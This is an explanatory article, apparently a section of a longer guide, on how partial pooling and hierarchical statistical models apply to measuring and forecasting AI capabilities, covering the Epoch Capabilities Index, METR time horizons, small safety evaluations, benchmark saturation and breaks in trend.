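Calculating the weight is worthwhile only if a formula can do at least as well as forecasters' final judgements, given the same inputs. Psychologists have compared such judgements with formulas since the 1950s, mostly on questions about patients, students and prisoners.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that very simple formulas can predict well. In one example, judges predicted graduate students' grades from ten measures, such as test scores and earlier marks. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the measures with equal weights, after putting them on a common scale, gave a correlation of 0.60. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which facts matter and in which direction, but poor at combining them. His result suggests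 that consistently giving the base rate and the case-specific forecast equal weight may work better than choosing a new weight for each case.

William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two performed about equally well in many studies, but formulas are usually cheaper and anyone can check them. However, these studies had hundreds of similar cases and fairly stable conditions, which forecasters of AI milestones usually lack.

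The closest evidence on AI comes from the 2022 tournament. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants was much more accurate than the typical individual but did not clearly beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On AI benchmarks, predicting no change can be very inaccurate. For the four benchmarks in the 2025 survey, it would have missed by an average of 40 points, compared with 10 for the median forecast. Extending the trend is harder to beat, and Epoch AI suggests that forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because respondents did not extend the trend.

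Neither rule uses the forecasters' estimates, so these comparisons do not test partial pooling. A direct test would apply the formula to forecasters' recorded base rates and unadjusted estimates on AI questions, using weights from earlier questions, and compare the results with their final answers.

The best argument for letting people overrule a formula is that the formula can omit a decisive fact. Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) began the debate, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. It may be right 90% of the time, but anyone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it.

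The 2025 survey included a fact of this kind. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey first appeared, but OpenAI's new o3 model then reached 24%. A formula fitted to the older scores would have started too low. But respondents also relied on facts that only seemed decisive. Many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous, and the median forecast was 20 points too low.

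Partial pooling still works when the forecaster knows a decisive fact, because σ can differ between forecasts. If the fact reduces the forecaster's typical error from 8 months to 2, the weight on the forecast rises from 0.61 to 0.96 and the pooled estimate falls from 16.7 months to 12.5. The forecaster should state the smaller error, and the reason for it, before the outcome is known. An analyst can then keep a separate record of these confident forecasts. If their typical error turns out to be 7 months instead of 2, the forecaster has been treating too many facts as decisive, and the next such forecast should get a weight of about two-thirds.

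## Partial pooling in the measurement of AI capabilities

A forecast of AI progress usually starts from an estimate of what current AI systems can do, and an error in that estimate carries over into the forecast. Raw benchmark scores make poor estimates because few systems are run on the same tests, and saturated tests no longer separate the best systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizons from METR, a research nonprofit, are two attempts to put many systems on one scale. Both involve estimating several numbers for each system or benchmark, so the analysts must decide which to pool. Unlike someone forecasting a single milestone, they have enough data to test that choice.

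### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who took different exams. It estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The ECI treats each AI system as a test-taker and each benchmark as a single question with partial credit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

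Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. System A takes only the easy one and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. System C takes only the hard one and scores 50%, which puts it level with that benchmark's difficulty. We can't rank A and C from these two results alone. But system B takes both benchmarks and scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, so it is 2 units above the first and 1 unit below the second. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units harder, and C is 2 units more capable than A. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI links 41 benchmarks in this way, through systems that have taken several of them.

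A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates similar systems well, but only systems whose ECI is near its difficulty.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any expected score. It has no natural unit either, because doubling all the distances and halving all the slopes would also leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the zero and the unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in early November 2026, at 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

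### The Bayesian ECI

Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model that month. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the purpose was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare AI systems directly. Fitting the model produces thousands of sets of plausible values for all the unknowns. An analyst can estimate the probability that one system is more capable than another by calculating the share of sets in which it ranks higher.

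The model partially pools two properties of benchmarks, one of which is the slope. The logarithms of the slopes follow a bell curve, and the model estimates that curve's standard deviation from the data. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about two-thirds of benchmarks have slopes between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical one.

The other is the noise level, which is how far scores tend to differ from the expected score. In the model, this gap narrows near 0% and 100%. For example, a benchmark with a typical gap of 10 points at an expected score of 50% has a gap of 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Each benchmark has its own noise level, which the model shrinks towards a typical value.

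The model does not partially pool capability or difficulty. Their priors are flat over a range wide enough to include every plausible value, so the model does not pull its estimate of one system's capability towards those of other systems.

This choice helps anyone who uses the ECI to study progress, because the model makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, developer or computing power. If the model pulled each system's score towards the trend for its release date, a system that broke the trend would look more ordinary than it was, and a plot of the ECI against time would partly reflect the assumed trend. Pooling towards the average of all systems would distort the newest systems' scores even more, because the best scores have been rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024.

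Flat priors also let readers do their own pooling without counting a base rate twice. The toy calculation in *a benchmark is a sensor* shows how much the precision of an ECI estimate can vary. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4, because the benchmark is nearly saturated. Suppose a forecaster's trend line predicts 168 for a new system, and systems typically differ from the line by 3 points. If the system's measured ECI is 176 with a standard deviation of 4, the measurement gets a weight of 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36, and the pooled estimate is 170.9. With a standard deviation of 0.75, the weight would be 0.94 and the pooled estimate 175.5. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals, which are about 3.3 standard deviations wide, so readers can make this calculation for any system in the index.

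Without shrinkage, estimates are less accurate for systems with few useful scores. Like the Salvadoran city with the highest raw infection rate, such a system is more likely to appear at the top or bottom of a ranking by luck. Epoch AI limits the problem by including a system only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This is a crude substitute for shrinkage, because a system with three such scores gets no estimate, while a system with four gets an estimate with no shrinkage.

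Scores of exactly 100% cause a different problem because the model's beta distribution cannot produce them, so Epoch AI changes them to 99.9%. Changing them to 99% would not be equivalent, since the model works with the log-odds of a score, which are 6.9 for 99.9% and 4.6 for 99%. Less than two weeks after the switch to the Bayesian ECI, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement value affects the results.

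Forecasters who use the ECI should also save a dated copy of it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a system's value can shift slightly when results for other systems are added, because the program fits all the scores together.

### METR's slope correction

METR measures capability in human working time, which is easier to interpret. It has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that would each take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. Each AI system typically gets eight attempts at each task. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts.

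METR uses a relative of the ECI formula, with the logarithm of a task's length in place of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the system's 50% horizon and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fitted h and β separately for each system, so it did no pooling across systems.

Until 3 March 2026, however, METR's program also contained an unintended penalty proportional to the square of the slope. Such a penalty acts like a bell-curve prior centred on zero, so the program shrank every slope towards zero. That value is implausible, because it would mean that a system is as likely to complete a 20-hour task as a one-second task. Unlike James and Stein's formula, the penalty did not weaken when the data were far from its target.

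This distorts the horizons. Suppose, for example, that a strong system completes 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.70, its 50% horizon is 7.2 hours. With a slope of 0.65, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the horizon becomes 8.4 hours. For a weak system, most of the evidence comes from tasks longer than its horizon, so a flatter curve makes the horizon shorter. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The penalty had also made most 80% horizons too short.

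Shrinking the slopes towards zero made little sense, so METR tested shrinking them towards their average instead. It left out one system's results on one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results, then repeated this for every system and family. The predictions kept improving as METR pulled the slopes harder towards their average. At the limit, all the systems share one slope, and this version predicted the missing results better than any other curve METR tried.

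A shared slope is complete pooling. The result shows that a system's own data measure its slope too poorly to be worth using, much as 45 at-bats were too few for most of the baseball players, but AI systems may still have different slopes. The horizons remain unpooled, so a shared slope would make METR's method resemble the ECI, which also pools slopes but not capabilities.

Fitting a separate slope for each system can also lower a system's horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks. When METR edited the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had been flattening the fitted curve, and without them it was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. If the slope is fixed, additional successes can only lengthen a system's horizon.

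Pooling slopes deals with only part of the uncertainty. The choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Using only METR's private tasks cuts the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours. The task lengths are also noisy, since about a fifth of individual timings miss a task's true length by a factor of three or more. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers the 50% horizons of leading systems by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Jonas Moss, who reanalysed METR's data in 2026, argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

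### One curve for all systems

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the shared slope again on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They split the 79 task families into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. The shared slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 metrics, which combined four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks.

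Nguyen and Fithian then dropped the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Their first new model replaces the straight line with a flexible curve. METR had tried fitting a separate flexible curve for each system, but there was too little data for that, and the curves predicted less well than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one curve for all 26 systems, which the data could support, and it beat the straight line on all 12 metrics.

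Their second model, which also won on all 12, partially pools the difficulties of the tasks:

difficulty for AI = value predicted from human time + family effect + remainder

This has the same structure as the coaching study with hours as a predictor. A task's estimated difficulty combines the results of every system that attempted it with the difficulty expected for its length. The family effect accounts for the tendency of similar tasks to be unusually easy or hard together.

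The second model also allows for similarity between repeated attempts at the same task. In 83% of cases, a system either passed all of its attempts at a task or failed all of them. If attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks.

The fitted curve is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which are about equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some systems in the flat range, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the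 flexible curve nearly coincide, so a forecaster who starts from the latest horizons gains little from using the curve.

The model also estimates each system's ability on an abstract scale before converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the second model's own horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may measure general ability on its tasks more than the length of task a system can complete. They also warn that the relationship between the time a task takes people and its difficulty may not hold beyond the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours.

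### Evaluations with few results

METR's tasks and the ECI's benchmarks provide enough data to estimate capability without pooling. Many safety evaluations are much smaller. A single attempt at a long task can cost hundreds of dollars, so an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results in each area.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a statistical framework for this situation called *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It treats evaluation results as nested, with repeated attempts inside questions, questions inside subject areas and subject areas inside broader domains. Evaluators usually average the results in each area and compare the averages, which discards information about how much the attempts and questions varied. HiBayES instead fits a hierarchical model to the individual results. The model partially pools the areas, so a low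 score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another.

Luettgau and colleagues also criticise safety thresholds that depend on a single number. If the threshold for concern is a 25% success rate, a system at 24.9% is hardly safer than one at 25.1%. They recommend using the probability that the true rate is above the threshold.

Suppose a system completes 4 of 12 tasks in one hazardous area, or 33%. Based on only these results and a flat prior, the chance that its true rate exceeds 25% is 79%. Now suppose the system's success rate averages 20% across related areas, and this average deserves as much weight as 10 tasks. The pooled estimate is (2 + 4) / (10 + 12), or 27%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 25% falls to 57%.

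If the capability areas are alike, the pooled estimate is better. But a system might be unusually good at one dangerous task because its developer trained it on similar work, and pooling would hide the result the evaluator most needs to see. The cancer trials had the same weakness when a drug worked for only some tumour types, although there the main error was that the drug appeared to work for types where it didn't. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should report the unpooled estimate alongside the pooled one and use a robust prior, which reduces the pooling for an area whose results differ greatly from the rest of its group.

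### Gaps that pooling cannot fill

Testing on more tasks does not always help. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 attempts by AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Depending on the benchmark, the reliability of rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying language models, because some models do better with one scaffold and others with another.

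Reliability here means the share of variance that comes from real differences, as in Kelley's formula. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. If the goal is to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

Some comparisons have no data to support them. In the earlier example, only system B connected A with C. Without B, a hierarchical prior on capability would still produce an estimate of the gap between A and C, but that estimate would depend on the prior. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about groups of results that share no models or scaffolds.

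A version of the ECI with four skills instead of one shows how much priors may have to contribute when scores are sparse. Its developers wanted to put people and AI systems on the same scales. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI systems do the reverse. Because no single number can produce both rankings, the model estimates separate abilities for abstract puzzles, science, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests, along with how much each benchmark depends on each skill.

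Only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six for each test-taker. With so little data, many combinations of skills fit equally well, and repeated runs of the same program found different sets of skills. The developers first added prior information about people, requiring a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, with similar rules for other groups. The results still differed between runs, so they added a softer assumption that each release in a family, such as Claude Opus, tends to improve on the previous one, and by more when the gap between releases is longer. With both additions, all ten runs found the same four skills.

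The priors also improved predictions of left-out scores, so they did more than force the runs to agree. But four of the ten runs still placed the human groups much lower on long agent tasks than the other six did. In those four runs, leading AI systems were close to passing every human group in the summer of 2026, while in the other six they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist. Both versions fit the scores equally well, so the data cannot show which is right, and averaging them would be misleading, as with the benchmark forecast of 37 months.

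The four-skill model's prior assumes that new releases are better than old ones, an assumption Epoch AI avoids. A rising line on one of the model's charts therefore partly reflects the prior. Nobody has run the older question-answering tests on current leading systems, so the estimates of those systems' question-answering ability come almost entirely from the prior. For this reason, the developers left that skill out of their forecasts.

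### What one point means

Critics accept that these scales rank AI systems reasonably well but doubt that equal distances on them represent equal amounts of progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the ECI formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% as one unit each. Those distances come from the formula's logistic curve, and other S-shaped curves may fit the scores about as well. The formula also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve after shifting and stretching. If chess puzzles and coding tests follow different curves, the data determine only the order of the systems.

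Time horizons have natural units, but it is still unclear how they relate to capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale, the increase was about 1.3 doublings.

The tests also change along with the systems. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are particularly good at. Adding them may have tilted the ECI towards these skills and made progress seem faster. In an earlier version of the index, the slopes of newer benchmarks were about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and about twice as steep without shrinkage. The Bayesian ECI still draws all slopes from one distribution, which treats old and new benchmarks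 as exchangeable. Adding release year as a predictor of slope would relax this assumption, but it would not show whether the newer tests measure the same ability as the older ones.

One reply is that the broad picture does not depend on exact distances. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the systems' rank order, so moderate changes to the curve would leave most of the chart looking the same. Analysts can also test the worry by refitting the index with other curves, or by scoring each system only on benchmarks that are older than it. The apparent acceleration would probably be an artefact of the method if it disappeared under these tests, but its survival would not fully satisfy the critics, because the index could be stable and still measure the wrong thing.

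Some forecasts don't depend on the units. An ECI of 160 corresponds to an expected score of about 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML, and these figures would stay the same if Epoch AI stretched the scale and adjusted the slopes to match. Extrapolations depend more on the choice of scale, because progress that follows a straight line on one scale can follow a curve on another. Two forecasters can therefore project different dates from the same scores. Anyone who extrapolates should repeat the forecast on a second reasonable scale and widen the range if the date moves.

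## Forecasting AI progress from grouped trends

The benchmark examples so far have pooled only each benchmark's lifetime, which ignores the scores a new benchmark produces long before it is saturated. A hierarchical growth model pools whole curves of scores over time, so a forecaster can use a new benchmark's early scores and draw on older benchmarks for what cannot be inferred from those scores.

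### Borrowing a growth curve

The best score on a benchmark usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the top. The simplest curve of this shape is:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the number of months since release, L is the ceiling, m is the month in which the score reaches half the ceiling, and k is the speed. If the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds of the score rise by k every month. Going from 10% to 90% raises the log-odds by 4.4, which takes 22 months at a speed of 0.2.

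In the hierarchical version, the benchmarks' speeds come from a shared distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speeds average 0.20 with a between-case spread τ of 0.08, and that scores typically miss their curve by 0.4 log-odds, which is about 10 percentage points near a score of 50%. The best score on a new benchmark is 10% at release, 20% after three months and 40% after six.

1. Convert the scores to log-odds, which gives −2.20, −1.39 and −0.41. The best straight line through them rises by 0.30 a month.
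2. Find the standard error of that speed. It is 0.4 / √18, or 0.094, where 18 is the sum of the squared distances of the three dates from their average.
3. Calculate the weight on the benchmark's own speed, 0.08² / (0.08² + 0.094²), or 0.42. The pooled speed is 0.42 × 0.30 + 0.58 × 0.20, or 0.24.
4. Draw a line with the pooled speed through the middle of the data, at month 3 and log-odds of −1.33. It reaches 90% nearly 18 months after release.

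The benchmark's own speed would have given about 15 months and the average speed about 21. The weight on the benchmark's own speed grows quickly, from 0.15 after two scores to 0.42 after three and 0.86 after six, because each new score also lengthens the period that the data cover.

The forecaster has to take the ceiling almost entirely from other benchmarks, since three scores of 40% or less provide almost no information about it. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 92% lengthens the estimate from nearly 18 months to more than 23, and with a ceiling below 90% the benchmark would never saturate. Even with more scores, it may not be possible to determine the ceiling. Krakauer had seven to ten record scores for each benchmark. On two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, a straight line fitted better than either S-curve. On HumanEval, a coding test, the best curve levelled out at an impossible 104%.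 A model that pooled the ceilings and capped them at 100% would not have produced that figure.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also borrows speeds this way, but over hours instead of months. It fitted S-curves to the scores of five AI models on 51 long tasks, for working times of 2 to 12 hours. It took a typical slope from other tasks in the same category and penalized curves for departing from it. For 53 of the 252 combinations of task and model, no curve with exactly the borrowed slope could pass through the first two scores. A penalty can still give an estimate in such cases, whereas requiring the group's slope would contradict the data.

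The ECI helps explain why speeds differ. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep slope on that scale saturates quickly. At 14 ECI points a year, going from 10% to 90% would take a year and a half on ARC-AGI and almost four years on WeirdML. The speeds are also not independent, because they all depend on how fast capability grows. If capability grows twice as fast, scores on every benchmark rise twice as fast, and an average speed from 2023 will be too low.

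Scores on some benchmarks rise far faster than usual. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier, while Fable 5, released six and a half months later, scored 88%. That is a speed of at least 0.64, more than five standard deviations above the average in the example. A real model should therefore use a bell curve for the logarithm of the speed, which makes such cases less surprising.

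### Benchmarks that nobody has solved yet

Averages based only on saturated benchmarks overstate speed and understate lifetime. Such averages can leave out many benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found that only 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied were highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before all the patients have died. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each case for as long as anyone has observed it. Suppose four benchmarks saturated after 6, 9, 12 and 15 months, and six others are still unsaturated at ages of 3, 5, 8, 12, 18 and 24 months. The four finished ones have a median lifetime of 10.5 months. To include the rest, the forecaster looks at each month in which a benchmark saturated and asks how many benchmarks were still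 unsaturated and under observation just before it. There were eight at month 6, six at month 9, five at month 12 and three at month 15. The estimated share that survive past month 15 is:

7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.39

The share was 0.58 just before month 15, so the estimated median lifetime is 15 months, nearly 50% longer than the figure from finished cases.

A growth model makes better use of unfinished cases than the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts a benchmark at 30% after two years only as one that has lasted at least two years. A growth model also uses the benchmark's scores, which show that progress on it is slow. This works less well when every system still scores close to zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, suspect that their model overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on them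 lie on the flat early part of the curve.

Both methods assume that a benchmark stops being tracked for reasons unrelated to how soon it would have saturated. But evaluators often drop a test because it looks too easy. The initial choice of benchmarks matters too. Akhtar and colleagues required many of their benchmarks to appear in at least five AI developers' reports, which probably leaves out tests that models solved before anyone adopted them.

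The data also suggest that old and new benchmarks do not belong in one group. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. If every benchmark had the same constant chance of saturating each month, at least 75% of the older ones should have been saturated by now. Either newer benchmarks saturate faster, or a minority of benchmarks are very hard to saturate. A model could account for the first possibility by including release year as a predictor, and for the second by allowing saturation speed to vary widely between benchmarks.

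### Pooling does not choose the shape

The growth model assumes an S-curve, which is reasonable for a score that cannot exceed 100%. METR's time horizon has no such limit, so the forecaster must also choose the shape of the trend.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four versions of a model to the same results, varying only how ability grew over time. Each version partially pooled the difficulties of METR's tasks, much like Nguyen and Fithian's second model. The four versions scored almost the same at predicting left-out results, but their forecasts differed.

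| Growth of ability | One-month horizon (mean date) | 125-year horizon (mean date) | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | None |

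A straight line means the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, which Moss estimates at once every 4.3 months. Under the quadratic and power-law curves, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Pooling gave better estimates of the tasks and systems, but the shape of the trend belongs to the whole series, and there is only one. To pool shapes, a forecaster would need many comparable trends that have already ended. Without them, the weight on each shape stays close to the forecaster's initial choice. If we treat Moss's intervals as bell curves, the chance of a 125-year horizon before 2031 is about 1% under the straight line and roughly 85% under the quadratic. Weighting the two equally gives 43%, which depends almost entirely on the choice of weights.

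Moss also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior. Anyone who fits a trend can compare the two distributions, and if they match, the forecast is an assumption untested by the data.

Adding METR's older results did not help distinguish between the curve shapes either. It introduced a kink around mid-2024 that no single smooth curve fits well.

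Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are too long by a factor of ten has held up less well. It depended on whether the success rate is for a task of average difficulty for its length or for a task picked at random, since a few very hard tasks lower the rate for random ones. People who work with METR replied that its method is already closer to the random-task definition, and Moss withdrew the description of METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two models may differ because many task lengths are only estimates, and people have completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. In Moss's model, switching definitions delays the milestones by 10 to 20 months, less than the gap between shapes for the 125-year horizon.

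### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted the same kind of curve and put that point far in the future.

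How each method measures error explains at least part of this difference. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Early systems had horizons of seconds or a few minutes, so any curve that starts near zero fits them, and the last few systems determine its shape. METR uses logarithms, so a doubling from one minute to two counts as much as one from one hour to two. The S-curve had a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because the two methods minimise different errors and both are judged on the data they were fitted to.

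The S-curve proved wrong almost immediately. A curve of this kind levels out at twice its height at the steepest point. METR had originally estimated a horizon of a little over two hours for GPT-5, which came out two months after that point, so the curve's ceiling was below five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest system in the data, had a horizon of 293 minutes, about as high as the curve could go. Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of 12 hours, well above the ceiling.

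The paper's second model multiplies two S-curves, one for base language models and one for reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem step by step. It places the steepest point of the reasoning curve in June 2026. Its forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flatten.

The ECI shows no flattening so far. The record rose from 162 in June to 174 in early November, though part of that rise may come from the switch to the Bayesian ECI and from the usual small shifts in scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 161 in the September data but 162 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Shifts of that size are too small to make a plateau look like a 12-point rise. However, the ECI covers different tasks from METR's, and a few months is a short test of the second model.

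The argument behind the model is better than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints gives rapid, roughly exponential growth until the last midpoint, followed by a plateau. Steady growth can therefore come from a series of breakthroughs, each of which eventually stops adding to it. Anyone who extends the exponential assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. Past breakthroughs would be the reference class for that assumption, but the model contains only two.

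### A break in the trend

Reasoning models changed the trend in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record among reasoning models when they came out, and another to the 10 record-setters among earlier, non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for the earlier models rises by 6.

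A forecaster can pool the two groups completely and fit one line to every model that set an overall record, or separate them and use only the reasoning models. A third option is to let the rate drift, so that recent models count for more. A crude way to do that is to fit a line to the latest four record-setting models. The table shows what each method would have forecast a year ahead, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores for models released since the start of 2023.

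| Forecast made | For | One line | Reasoning models only | Latest four records | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | September 2025 | 131 | No models yet | 144 | 150 |
| January 2025 | January 2026 | 145 | 167 | 168 | 155 |
| September 2025 | September 2026 | 161 | 165 | 164 | 162 |

The single line missed the acceleration and was still 10 points too low a few months later. Separating the groups could not help before the first reasoning model came out, and in January 2025 it relied on a line through just two models, which overshot by 12 points. The drifting rate did best in September 2024 but overshot by as much in January. By September 2025 there were enough reasoning models for all three methods to come within 3 points.

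Partial pooling should be most useful in a situation like January 2025, when two reasoning models three months apart implied a rate of 23 points a year. Reasoning models scatter around their trend line by about 1.2 points, so a rate estimated from these two has a standard error of about 6. The older models had been improving by about 5 points a year. If rates differ between eras with a standard deviation of 6, the new rate gets a weight of 0.48 and the pooled rate is 14 points a year. Extrapolating at that rate from the level of the two reasoning models gives 156 for January 2026, and the actual record was 155.

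However, the near-perfect forecast was partly luck, because nobody in January 2025 could have estimated the standard deviation of 6 when there had been only one earlier era. A standard deviation of 2 would have given a forecast of 148, and a standard deviation of 12 would have given 162. Partial pooling would have avoided the worst errors at any of these values.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a more systematic test. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each of four capability measures, predicted the later part, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated this. It mainly compared the curves by their error over the six months after each cut-off. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A single line did best on the fourth measure, which was based on WeirdML.

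This is evidence against complete pooling, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines. The analysts also knew when reasoning models had appeared, which a forecaster in early 2024 did not. None of the eight curves partially pooled the two rates, so the test does not show whether partial pooling would have done even better.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models directly on the results. The exception, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so any acceleration might have been too small to detect. A forecaster of robotics or office work should therefore shrink the acceleration towards zero unless there is evidence of it in that field.

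The size of the break also depends on where the analyst puts it. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* used data back to 2021 and divided the record by date instead of by type of model. It found that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The placement matters even more when the break is recent. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises an analysis of Claude models in which the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one if the break comes at Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times if it comes one release later, at Opus 4.6. After such a late break there are too few models to estimate a rate, and a high score for the newest model can look like a new trend.

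### Forecasts and alarms from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*

Ho and colleagues tested how soon a forecaster could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They simulated benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, then fitted a line with one bend and flagged an acceleration if the second part was steep enough. With realistic noise and all models speeding up, this method detected the change within two or three months.

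But when progress had not sped up, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method catches 90% of such cases, an alarm raises that chance to only 37%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. On the actual scores, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which the rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the factor of two they required.

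Leading models had been improving by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 ECI points a year, judging by two models that appear on both scales. The paper extended this trend to forecast a score of 4.4 in October 2028, which corresponds to an ECI of about 192. Epoch AI's later trend line for reasoning models gives about 195 for the same date.

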